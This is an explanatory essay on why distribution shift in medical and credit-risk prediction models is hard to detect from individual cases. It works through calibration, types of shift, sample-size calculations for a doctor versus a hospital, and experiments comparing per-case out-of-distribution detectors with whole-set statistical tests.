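# Why distribution shift is invisible at the level of individual cases

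## What distribution shift is and what a single prediction can show

A prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded facts about a case (its inputs) to estimate the probability of some outcome. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will develop sepsis or die after surgery, and lenders use them to estimate which borrowers will default. Developers build and test a model on data from particular people at a particular time. Distribution shift is a difference between those data and the data the model is now used on. For example, the patients may be younger or the economy weaker. Such a shift can make the model's predictions worse even if nobody has changed the software. In many workplaces a professional checks each prediction before anyone acts on it, and people might expect that professional to notice the problem.

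Take a patient whose estimated risk of dying after heart surgery is 10%, and who dies. Was the model wrong?

Her death doesn't show that the model was wrong, because a 10% estimate already allows for some deaths. If no patient with that estimate ever died, the model would be overestimating the risk. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, gives the usual standard that a 10% prediction is correct if about 10% of such patients die. This standard applies to a group of patients, so one death can't show whether the model meets it.

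### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

That standard concerns calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, defines a scoring function s as calibrated if, for every score r, P(Y = 1 | s = r) = r, where Y = 1 means that the outcome occurs. If s is calibrated, a tenth of the people who score 0.1 have the outcome.

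Discrimination is how well a model gives higher estimates to people who go on to have the outcome than to people who don't. Researchers usually measure it by the AUC, the chance that a randomly picked person with the outcome has a higher estimate than a randomly picked person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A model can rank patients well and still misestimate their risk. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The two ranked patients about equally well (AUC 0.771 and 0.776), but NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. With a treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2. A doctor looking at one man's score of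 22% could not have told from that score whether the model that produced it overestimated risk.

The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a group, and a model learns the base rate of its training data. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) imagine a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. At a hospital where 20% have it, the model may underestimate patients' risk, though it may still rank them by risk just as well. Guan and colleagues cite research on models of acute kidney injury over nine years, in which discrimination (how well a model ranks patients by risk) held steady while calibration (how closely predicted risks match actual rates) drifted.

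### Four kinds of shift

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) traces the field's vocabulary to work by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues in 2009, Moreno-Torres and colleagues in 2012 and Gama and colleagues in 2014. Usage still varies, with prevalence shift also called "label shift" or "prior-probability shift", and concept shift also called "concept drift". Below, X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome.

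In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X), stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that developers train on elderly patients and a hospital then uses on younger ones, where the signs of disease mean the same in both groups. In lending, applicants' incomes might fall and their debts rise, while an applicant with any given income and debt remains as likely to default as before. A model would stay calibrated through such a shift if its estimate were right for every combination of inputs, but Van Calster and colleagues regard that degree of calibration as a utopia. Real models are right, at best, on average over groups, and that average changes when the mix within a group changes.

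A prevalence shift is a change in how common an outcome is, while cases with and without the outcome look the same as before (P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of seasonal flu. A patient with flu looks much the same in January as in July, but flu is more common in January, so the same fever is more likely to be flu. For lending, *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) distinguishes changes in borrowers' recorded features from a change in the default rate itself. In a pure prevalence shift, defaults become more common, but defaulters' records look the same as before, and so do repayers'.

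Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and outcome, so that the same inputs mean a different risk. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, mention statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, whose use leaves older models of cardiovascular risk miscalibrated. A lender whose scorecard had no input for job security would have the same problem if a large local employer began laying people off, because applicants with unchanged scores would be riskier than before. A prevalence shift also changes what a given set of inputs means, as the fever example shows, but correcting for the new base rate is enough to repair the model. After a concept shift, the pattern the model learned may itself be out of date.

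Subgroup shift is a covariate shift in which a kind of case already present in the original data becomes more or less common. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, discuss software that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Its makers might validate it on images from many hospitals, and clinics with poorer cameras might then become its main users. Each image would still resemble some in the original data, so a check for out-of-distribution cases would not detect the shift. Similarly, a lender might build a scorecard on many kinds of applicants, including a few who are self-employed, and then use it mostly on self-employed applicants after opening a new sales channel.

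Real shifts usually combine several types, and even people with all the data may have to separate them by elimination. In the procedure from *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026), validators first check whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains a scorecard's decline, then whether covariate shift does. They attribute only the remaining decline to the model itself. These checks require data from the whole loan portfolio.

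### Why one outcome cannot refute a risk estimate

A single case can refute a forecast of 0% or 100%, but any estimate in between allows both outcomes. The surgical patient's death slightly favours a higher estimate over a lower one, though it takes many cases to tell a doubled risk from an unchanged one.

It is hard to say what her own true risk would be, which makes it hard to argue that the model was wrong because her risk was really, say, 40%. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that one can classify an event in various ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually treat this as a defect of theories that define probability as frequency. Hájek argues that versions of the other main interpretations, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief, have the same problem, so one can't easily avoid it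 by changing one's philosophy of probability.

In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer can take the death rate among people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits as his risk. If the insurer also matches on exercise and alcohol, the group changes, and so does the rate. Dawid sees no clear reason why the rate should settle at a stable value, which he calls a "deep" risk, as details are added, and little evidence that it does. Such evidence would be hard to gather, because each added detail shrinks the matching group until only Sam is left. The same problem arises in simpler examples, such as that of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. One could estimate his risk of failing from his own failure rate in other subjects or from other students' failure rate in statistics. Both estimates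 are reasonable, and they will usually differ.

Dawid then works in the other direction, letting a forecaster announce any individual probabilities and comparing them with what happens. Where it rains every second day, a forecaster who announces 50% every evening is calibrated overall, and so is one who announces only 0% or 100% and is always right. To tell them apart, one has to check calibration on subsets of the days, such as the odd-numbered ones. Dawid extends the tests to every subset that one could pick out with the forecaster's own information. Any two sets of forecasts that use the same information and pass all these tests must converge in the long run.

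This strong result holds only in the long run. One could typically change the forecasts for any finite number of people and still pass the test, so it doesn't give any single person a definitive risk. Dawid concludes that we can test forecasts "in the large", but that "there are no such things" as objective individual risks by which to grade a single forecast. A forecaster's good record over many cases gives us limited confidence in the next forecast.

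The surgical patient's 10% cannot be graded alone on either of two views of the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) dismisses the problem because one can choose a prediction method that is well calibrated on the sets one cares about. That may be right, but the remedy still applies to sets. Hu, who writes about fairness between groups, questions the choice of set. For any imperfect model, one can define a group that contains only the people on whom it errs, so no such model is calibrated within every group to which a patient belongs.

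Models that do equally well overall can still disagree about individuals. This is called predictive multiplicity, and *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes it as closely related to the reference class problem. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk of ovarian cancer for the same 100 patients with 59,400 models. They varied the modelling method, the way of handling the measurements, the hospital behind the training data and the random sample of patients. With training samples of 10,000 synthetic patients, generated from real records, the models still discriminated well, with a mean AUC above 0.9. Yet the middle 95% of the estimates for one patient spanned 39 percentage points on average. With 10% as the threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models pointed to a different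 decision from the majority. Cancer was common in this group, at 37%, and the spreads would have been narrower for a rarer outcome. Even so, a doctor who disagrees with a model about one patient has learned very little about the model, because another model with the same overall record might have produced the doctor's figure.

### A wrong output and a worse model

Even if there are no true individual risks, a reviewer can be right that an output is wrong in a sense that matters to the patient. Somebody may have mistyped a laboratory value, or the doctor may know something relevant that is not among the model's inputs. In the second case, the doctor has a richer information base, in Dawid's terms, and the doctor's better-informed estimate should replace the model's.

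Whether a doctor should override an output is a separate question from whether the model has become worse. A model that performs exactly as it did on its first day will still produce outputs that a well-informed doctor should override. It can also deteriorate without producing any that look odd. In the hospital with twice the sepsis rate, for example, every estimate can be somewhat too low without any of them being absurd. Guan and colleagues draw a similar distinction between anomalies, where one corrupted or bizarre input causes a sudden failure, and shifts, where performance usually erodes gradually.

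*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to stating the consequence for oversight. It examines the database where the US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of harm and malfunction from medical devices. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease that the patient turns out not to have. That result alone can't show whether the device malfunctioned, since 80% leaves a 20% chance of no disease. If the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it appears miscalibrated. But a system that takes in reports one incident at a time cannot record that finding, because none of the 100 results is an incident.

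### The argument in premises

In case-by-case review, a professional checks each output before anyone acts on it. This has the same structure as that reporting system. Here is the argument that such review will usually miss distribution shift.

1. When a model degrades, what changes is a rate: how often the outcome follows a given score, or how often the model ranks cases correctly.
2. To see a change in a rate, a person needs to know the base rate, as it was and as it is now.
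3. The person also needs outcome feedback, which means learning what happened after a decision in a form that allows comparison with the prediction.
4. The person needs access to the model's inputs as well.
5. Someone who reviews single cases rarely has all of this.
6. So someone who reviews single cases can rarely see that a model has degraded.

The claim about rates is close to true by definition, given what calibration and discrimination mean. The need for outcome feedback also seems well supported, but Dolin and colleagues note that once a model is in use, the true outcomes are often late, expensive or unavailable. Lenders also face the problem of selective labels, because they learn whether approved borrowers repay but never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

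Inputs are the least necessary of the three. A person with a long list of scores and outcomes could detect miscalibration without seeing the inputs. Inputs matter mainly when outcomes are slow to arrive, because a change in the inputs may then be the earliest warning. They also help explain a decline once someone has found it, but they can't fully replace outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on systems for risk decisions, notes that indicators of a change in P(X) do not detect a change in P(Y | X), so they can miss a concept shift.

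The information reviewers have about outcomes depends on their job, and it probably varies a good deal. An emergency doctor may never learn what happened to a patient, while a specialist who follows the same patients for years will.

Finlayson and colleagues expect much more of clinicians. They want them to note when a model's predictions differ from their own judgment, and to flag models that begin to overpredict or underpredict systematically. Noticing a systematic error requires keeping a tally of many cases, even if only in memory. But clinicians can do that, and they also know about causes, such as a new scanner or a newly acquired rural practice, so they can suspect a shift before any rate has visibly changed. Even Dolin and colleagues, who want formal statistical monitoring, accept that clinicians detect declines, though perhaps after significant harm. "Invisible" may therefore be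 too strong a word. Each premise still needs to be checked against evidence, most simply by looking at how many cases one doctor sees.

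## One doctor and one hospital: how many cases reveal a doubled risk

Suppose a hospital's model predicts a 10% risk of a serious complication for each patient in one surgical group. This used to be right, but conditions have changed, and 20% of these patients now have the complication. The model still predicts 10%. One doctor treats four such patients a month, and the whole hospital treats 400. How long would the doctor and the hospital each need to detect the change?

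The doctor in this made-up case has advantages that real doctors lack. She learns and remembers every patient's outcome, and she draws exactly the conclusions that probability theory allows, which people fail to do in most experiments on judgment. She starts counting on the day the rate changes, and she knows that the rate must be either 10% or 20%. If she can't see the shift in her patients' outcomes, a real doctor with the same patients won't reliably see it there either.

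### What one patient's outcome shows

The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the shift has happened divided by its probability if it hasn't. For a patient who has the complication, the ratio is 0.20/0.10 = 2. For a patient who doesn't, it is 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. After each patient, the doctor multiplies her odds that the shift has happened by that patient's ratio. *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a chapter of online statistics notes, describes the same procedure for any series of yes-or-no outcomes.

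If she starts at even odds, one complication raises her probability of a shift from 50% to 67%, and one patient without a complication lowers it to 47%. But even odds overstate how often a model's error doubles. If she starts at 5%, one complication raises her probability only to about 10%. About six patients without a complication cancel the effect of one patient with one.

Suppose she has to guess after a single patient, and a shift and no shift are equally likely beforehand. Her best rule is to guess "shift" if the patient has the complication and "no shift" otherwise. She is then right 20% of the time if there is a shift and 90% of the time if there isn't, which averages 55%, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

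No rule can be right more than 55% of the time at even odds. This limit comes from the total variation distance between the two possibilities, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Here it is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) states that, for any test, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 1 minus this distance. In the example they add up to at least 0.90, so at even odds the doctor is wrong at least 45% of the time. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) presents the underlying theorem, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, as a warning that every test sometimes errs unless the two distributions have essentially no overlap.

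In case-by-case review she doesn't even have this much. She approves or overrides the output before the complication has had time to occur.

### How the evidence adds up

Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. A complication adds ln 2 = 0.693 to the doctor's running total, and a patient without one subtracts 0.118. If the shift is real, the average gain per patient is

0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 ≈ 0.044.

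This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, in units called nats. It measures how fast evidence for the truth accumulates.

Suppose she wants evidence of 20 to 1 before she raises the alarm, which is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. At 0.044 nats per patient, she needs about 68 outcomes on average, plus a few more because the last complication usually pushes the total past 3.0. At four patients a month, 68 patients take her 17 months. The hospital admits that many such patients in about five days. Both must then wait for the last outcomes to come in.

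If she thought at the start that a shift had a 5% chance, evidence of 20 to 1 only brings her to roughly even odds, so the threshold isn't too strict. It also limits false alarms. As *Wald’s Sequential Probability Ratio Test* explains, Abraham Wald showed in 1945 that, if there is no shift, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, however long she counts.

A standard sample-size formula gives nearly the same answer. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, happens to use these very rates, for a factory manager whose product line is 10% defective and who wants to detect a rise to 20%. The formula is

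N ≥ ((z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the old and new rates, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates one will accept. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real shift (the test's power), z₁ is 1.645, z₂ is 0.842 and N is about 69. The manager wants 90% power, which takes 102 items, or 112 with a correction for the fact that defects come in whole numbers. For the doctor, that would mean more than two years.

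The match between 68 and 69 is partly luck, because the two calculations set different standards. The formula fixes the number of patients in advance. In a sequential ratio test, the doctor checks the ratio after each patient and stops once it is high or low enough. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that this test needs the fewest observations on average among tests with the same error rates. Even so, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, it would need roughly 43 outcomes when the shift is real, which would take this doctor nearly 11 months.

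The figures depend heavily on the size of the change and on how common the outcome is. The table repeats the 20-to-1 calculation for other rates.

| Change in the true rate | Outcomes needed, on average | Doctor with 4 patients a month | Hospital with 400 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | about 6 | 6 weeks | less than a day |
| 10% to 20% | about 68 | 17 months | 5 days |
| 10% to 12% | about 1,425 | 30 years | 3.6 months |
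| 1% to 2% | about 766 | 16 years | 1.9 months |

Detecting that a 1% risk has doubled takes about 11 times as many cases as detecting that a 10% risk has doubled, because so few patients have the outcome. In medicine, the outcomes that people most want to predict are often rare.

The doctor also detects the shift sooner because she starts counting when it happens. If she had started a year earlier, her first 48 patients would on average have given her evidence of about 6 to 1 against a shift, and she would need about 40 more patients to offset it. Some control charts, which hospitals can use to monitor a rate over time, avoid most of this delay by never letting the tally fall below its starting point.

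### False alarms

A real doctor is unlikely to keep a running likelihood ratio. She might instead have a rough rule, such as worrying if four or more of her last 20 patients have had the complication, when she would expect only two.

The number of complications among 20 patients follows the binomial distribution, which NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* recommends for counts of defective items. If the doctor worries once she sees four complications, she will raise a false alarm 13% of the time when the rate is still 10%, and miss a doubled rate 41% of the time. Waiting for five complications would cut false alarms to 4% but raise misses to 63%.

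Exactly four complications in 20 patients favour a shift by only about 2.4 to 1. To reach 20 to 1 with the same number of patients, the doctor would need at least seven complications, and a real doubling produces that many only 9% of the time. So a doctor who sees a suspicious run of complications may well be right to worry, but she does not have enough evidence to say that the model has got worse.

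Her worry is more useful when combined with reports from her colleagues. Suppose the hospital's 400 patients a month are spread over 100 doctors like her, and each applies the rule of four to 20 patients. About 13 doctors would worry without a shift, and about 59 would worry after one. One worried doctor is weak evidence, but the number of worried doctors would clearly reveal the shift. Counting complications across the whole hospital would be even quicker. The hospital expects 40 a month at the old rate and 80 at the new one. If it raised the alarm at 60, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a shift would each be less than 1%.

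England's National Health Service began publishing death rates for individual surgeons in 2013. In *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (2016), Harrison, Drake and colleagues calculated how often these figures would identify a surgeon whose death rate was too high. In colon cancer surgery, the median surgeon had 55 operations on record over three years, and the median death rate within 90 days was 3%. A surgeon with a true rate of 9%, three times the median, would have had only about a 20% chance of being identified. For a 90% chance, the surgeon would have needed more than 200 operations. For cancers of the oesophagus and stomach, where 4.5% of patients died within 90 days, an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate would require about 300 operations, but the median surgeon had 23 in two years.

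Across all six procedures in the study, the published figures put every surgeon but one in the acceptable range. Harrison and colleagues do not find this surprising, and they warn that a rate within the expected range is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance. Judging a model poses the same statistical problem, because it also means comparing a count of deaths with an expected rate. So the warning also applies when a doctor says the model has seemed fine on her own patients.

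Small numbers of cases reveal even less when a hospital wants fewer false alarms. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* pools studies of operations to remove part of the pancreas, in which about 3% of patients died soon afterwards. If a hospital accepted only a one-in-a-thousand chance of accusing a blameless surgeon, a surgeon who did 50 operations a year would stand out only if their death rate was more than five times the average.

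### When the inputs carry no evidence

The reason the rate doubled hasn't mattered so far, but it is very important to anyone who hopes to notice the change before the outcomes arrive, by looking at the patients' records or the model's scores.

In one example of a pure concept shift, the same kinds of patients arrive in the same proportions, with the same ages and laboratory values, but 20% of them now have the complication instead of 10%.

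Inputs alone can't reveal the shift. Anything a reviewer or program calculates from the inputs of n patients is a function g(X₁, …, Xₙ), such as the average age, the share of high scores or the model's stated confidence. The inputs have the same joint distribution before and after the shift, so g has the same distribution too. Every set of inputs therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0. If a shift is as likely as no shift, the best guess about whether it happened is right 50% of the time for one patient or a million, so the hospital has no advantage over the doctor.

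*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the same condition for a change that is undetectable without true outcomes, and credits the point to work by Žliobaitė in 2010. But it adds that if the data pass through intermediate stages in which the inputs change, a program may be able to follow the drift from stage to stage, even when the inputs at the end look just like those at the start.

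Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a version of the result for scores that estimate how likely each prediction is to be wrong. Sanderink also tested, on a large set of images, whether pooling these scores could reveal that the model as a whole had failed. The pooled scores identified the affected sets very well when image quality was worse (AUC 0.955), but no better than guessing when only the correct labels had changed (AUC exactly 0.500).

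Sanderink mainly studies a model that ranks the shares of up to 100 American companies. In 2021 its rankings stopped working, but market volatility did not reveal this. Pooled error scores barely separated the model's bad days from its good ones (AUC about 0.55), while an index of how well its past rankings had turned out did much better (0.72). This was a simulation on past prices for one group of shares, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. In a test on risk decisions, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) found that under pure concept shift, all of its indirect measures of model quality showed exactly zero change.

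*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, one can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on new data without knowing the outcomes only if further assumptions determine the new relation between inputs and outcomes. It is enough to assume a pure prevalence shift, or a pure covariate shift in which the new inputs all fall within the range of the old ones. The paper's own method estimates accuracy from the share of predictions in which the model is confident, and on standard image and text collections it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues accept that it must fail on some shifts, and users can't tell from the inputs alone which kind of shift is under way.

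The theorem covers only recorded inputs, so a doctor who hears of a cause, such as a new supplier of surgical implants, may still suspect a problem early. She can't confirm it without outcomes, though. If the complication can appear up to 90 days after surgery, the hospital needs about 95 days instead of five, and the doctor about 20 months instead of 17. This wait makes the hospital only about six times as fast as the doctor, instead of 100 times.

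### When the outcome becomes rarer

A prevalence shift, by contrast, leaves traces in the inputs. Suppose the hospital uses a model to send alerts about a complication that 10% of its surgical patients have. The model sends an alert for 80% of the patients who will have the complication (its sensitivity) and sends none for 90% of those who won't (its specificity). Then surgery becomes safer, and the complication rate falls to 2%.

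Among 1,000 patients at the old rate, 100 have the complication and the model flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 patients without it, so 80 of 170 alerts (47%) are correct. At the new rate, only 20 patients have the complication. The model flags 16 of them, along with 98 of the 980 others, so 16 of 114 alerts (14%) are correct.

The model's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, so retesting them would reveal no problem. A doctor wouldn't notice anything odd in a single alert either, because a false alert today looks like a false alert from last year. False alerts have barely increased, from 90 to 98, but there are far fewer correct alerts than before.

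But the total number of alerts has fallen from 170 per 1,000 patients to 114, and counting alerts doesn't require knowing any outcomes. By the same 20-to-1 calculation, the drop shows after about 244 patients. That takes less than three weeks at a hospital that sees 400 patients a month, and about five years for a doctor who sees four. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) develops methods for detecting such changes as the data come in, without the true outcomes.

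If the hospital assumes that a prevalence shift caused the drop in alerts, it can solve for the new complication rate. The alert rate is 0.8 times the complication rate plus 0.1 times the rest, so 11.4% alerts imply a complication rate of 2%. If instead the mix of patients has changed and an alert means what it did before, 47% of alerts are still correct and the complication rate is about 7.5%. Both explanations fit the 114 alerts perfectly. Garg and colleagues give a more general example of this ambiguity, in which any method that is right about one kind of shift is wrong about the other. To choose between its two explanations, the hospital needs to know some patients' outcomes or have good outside reasons to believe one of them.

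### Large shifts, quick outcomes and busy doctors

Case-by-case review can detect a much larger increase in risk. If the true rate rose from 10% to 50%, each complication would have a likelihood ratio of 5, and two in a row would favor the higher rate by 25 to 1. The doctor would probably notice within a couple of months, even with four patients a month and no running tally.

The alerts' fall from 47% correct to 14% is so large that someone who learns whether each alert was right needs only about a dozen alerts to have 20-to-1 evidence of it. A nurse who gets one alert a day, and knows by evening whether it was right, would have that evidence in about two weeks, provided she knows that about half of the alerts used to be correct. A nurse who joined the ward after the change might conclude that the model had always been this bad.

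Early signs of an outcome can also shorten the wait. Sanderink judged the share-ranking model on returns from only part of each forecast period. For the kind of failure it is meant to catch, this check raised the alarm a median of 25 trading days sooner than a slower index of completed forecasts. A hospital might use fever or a return to the operating theatre similarly, if these reliably come before the complication.

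Some specialists see enough patients for a doubled risk to show in their own results. London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) summarises research by Kate Walker and colleagues. They counted a surgeon's performance as poor when the death rate was double the national one, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Low statistical power leads to false reassurance when examining surgical outcomes*. Heart surgeons did about 100 operations a year, and bowel cancer surgeons did about 10. With three years of data, about three-quarters of heart and hip-fracture surgeons had done enough operations for poor performance to be detectable, compared with 17% of bowel cancer surgeons.

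But even a whole hospital can have too few cases to reveal a doubled risk. *Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery* calculates how far a centre's death rate must rise above the benchmark before the centre stands out. For removal of the head of the pancreas, the benchmark is 2.7%. A centre with 20 operations would have to exceed it by 18.6 percentage points, and one with 200 operations by 4.2. A doubled death rate would add only 2.7 points, so even the larger centre usually wouldn't stand out.

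## The image experiment: checking each case against checking the whole set

Software can compare each new patient with the thousands of people whose data went into a model, which a doctor can't do. An out-of-distribution detector is a program that scores how closely a single case resembles the original data and flags the case if the score is too low. If such detectors could reveal distribution shift, a hospital could keep reviewing cases one at a time and add a warning beside each doubtful prediction.

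In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on pictures of handwritten digits. They used the detector ODIN, which had done best in a recent comparison of similar detectors.

### How ODIN scores one image

Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, designed ODIN to work with a neural network that already sorts images into classes, such as the ten digits. For an image x, the network computes a raw score fᵢ(x) for each class i and turns these scores into probabilities:

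pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T).

The highest of these probabilities is the network's confidence in its answer. ODIN assumes that a network is usually more confident about familiar images than unfamiliar ones, and it is meant to widen that difference. It uses a well-chosen value for the temperature, T, which controls how evenly the network spreads its probabilities. It also alters each image very slightly to raise the network's confidence, which tends to have more effect on familiar images. ODIN then flags every image whose confidence is below a threshold. The user sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, and the other 5% are false alarms.

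Koch and colleagues trained a network on every digit except 5, then gave it 5s. The detector ODIN flagged 80% of the 5s. Its AUC was 0.96, meaning that a random familiar digit had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a random 5.

They then trained a network on all ten digits and gave it a set that contained only 5s. ODIN flagged 4% of the 5s, slightly less than the 5% it flags among ordinary digits, and the AUC was 0.44. Other detectors and other shifts gave similar results.

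### Why the detector missed the 5s

The 5s in the second test were all normal, and the network had learned from thousands like them. The only change was that the other nine digits were missing, and a picture of a 5 contains no information about that.

This limits any detector that checks one case at a time. Suppose a subgroup makes up half of the original cases, and the detector flags 5% of all the original cases. Even if every flagged case came from that subgroup, the detector would flag only 10% of the subgroup. If every new case then came from that subgroup, at least 90% of the new cases would go unflagged.

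The limit is looser for rarer subgroups. About a tenth of the original digits were 5s, so a detector could have flagged up to about half of the 5s if somebody had known to design it for them. There is no limit for a subgroup that made up less than 5% of the original data, and very rare kinds of cases are hard to distinguish from new ones.

A person checking these digits would notice the change quickly. Each 5 favours "only 5s" over the usual mix by about 10 to 1, so two in a row favour it by about 100 to 1. But she can do this only because she can see which digit each image shows. In medicine, the subgroups that matter may differ in ways nobody can see or has recorded. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out that recorded details such as a patient's sex usually don't reflect the main reasons a model does better on some patients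 than on others.

### How a change in the mix lowers accuracy

A model's overall error rate is the average of its error rates in the subgroups, weighted by each subgroup's share of the data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) sets this out formally. When the shares change, the effect on the overall error rate depends on how much they change, how much the subgroups' error rates differ, and whether the harder or the easier subgroups grow.

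Koch and colleagues also used Camelyon17, a public collection of 50 microscope slides of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Other researchers had cut the slides into hundreds of thousands of small images, and the task is to say whether each image contains tumour cells. Hospitals prepare and stain tissue differently, so their images differ. In a follow-up paper, *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), Koch, Schürch and colleagues trained a model that was right on 86.0% of the test images overall, but on only 75.9% of those from hospital 4, which supplied 31% of the test images. If that hospital's share rose to 60%, overall accuracy would fall to about 82%, even though the model would be as accurate as before on each hospital's images.

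The 2022 study reported a drop in accuracy at hospital 3, so it used that hospital to simulate a harmful shift. In the follow-up, the model was right on 92.5% of hospital 3's images, one of its best results. The two models may have had different weaknesses, or the hospitals may have been numbered differently. Either way, a shift towards hospital 3 would have raised the follow-up model's accuracy.

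### Comparing two sets of images

Koch and colleagues then tried tests that compare a whole set of new images with a set of old ones. Such a test assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, then checks whether the difference between them is too large to be due to chance.

One of the tests uses a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two images are. It works as follows.

1. The tester splits both the old and the new images into a training part and a test part.
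2. A neural network learns from the training part how to summarise each image as a list of numbers. The kernel uses these numbers to score similarity, and training continues until the scores separate old images from new ones as well as possible.
3. In the test part, the tester takes the average similarity between two old images, adds the average similarity between two new images, and subtracts twice the average similarity between an old image and a new one. The result estimates the square of the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. It should be close to zero if nothing has changed.
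4. The tester then shuffles the test images into two random sets many times and repeats the calculation. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports a shift.

Liu, Xu and colleagues developed the version with a learned kernel in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) because simple kernels often fail to separate complicated data such as images. With a suitable kernel, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the test can detect any change in the inputs if it has enough images. However, it needs new images for training.

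The other test, from *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), uses the outputs of an existing model, so it needs no training on new images. The tester runs the model on both sets and records the probability the model gives each class for each image. For each class, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two curves, one for each set, that show what share of the images got a probability below 1%, below 2% and so on. It measures the largest gap between the curves. With ten classes there are ten tests, and any of them could raise a false alarm, so the significance threshold for each is divided by ten. This approach can detect a shift only if the shift changes the model's outputs.

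In the 2022 study, the kernel test reliably detected subgroup shifts that ODIN could not. In the follow-up, which tested tissue images from one hospital at a time, the kernel test did well from about 50 images, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was weaker and varied more between hospitals. The best results came from a third kind of test, which trains a network to tell old images from new ones, then checks whether the network's outputs on unseen images differ between the two sets.

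All the images in Camelyon17 come from 50 slides, and each hospital contributed only a handful, so these 50 images do not represent 50 patients. A test might partly be detecting peculiarities of a few slides, and a hospital that sees one new patient at a time could need longer to detect a shift than the figure suggests.

### How many images the tests need

The 2024 study by Koch and colleagues, which used 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients, gives more detailed figures. They trained a model to grade diabetic eye disease and simulated shifts by restricting the new images to one subgroup. The table shows how often the test that distinguishes old images from new ones detected the shift after training on 1,000 images from each set.

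| New images come only from | 10 new images | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs of the lowest usable quality | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Women | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, so the figures for women are no better than chance. Experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph either. With 30,000 training images, the test detected this shift 79% of the time from 500 new photographs. A clinic could detect it much sooner by counting the men and women in its records. The shift would have done no harm, because the model graded 88% of women's images correctly, compared with 87% overall.

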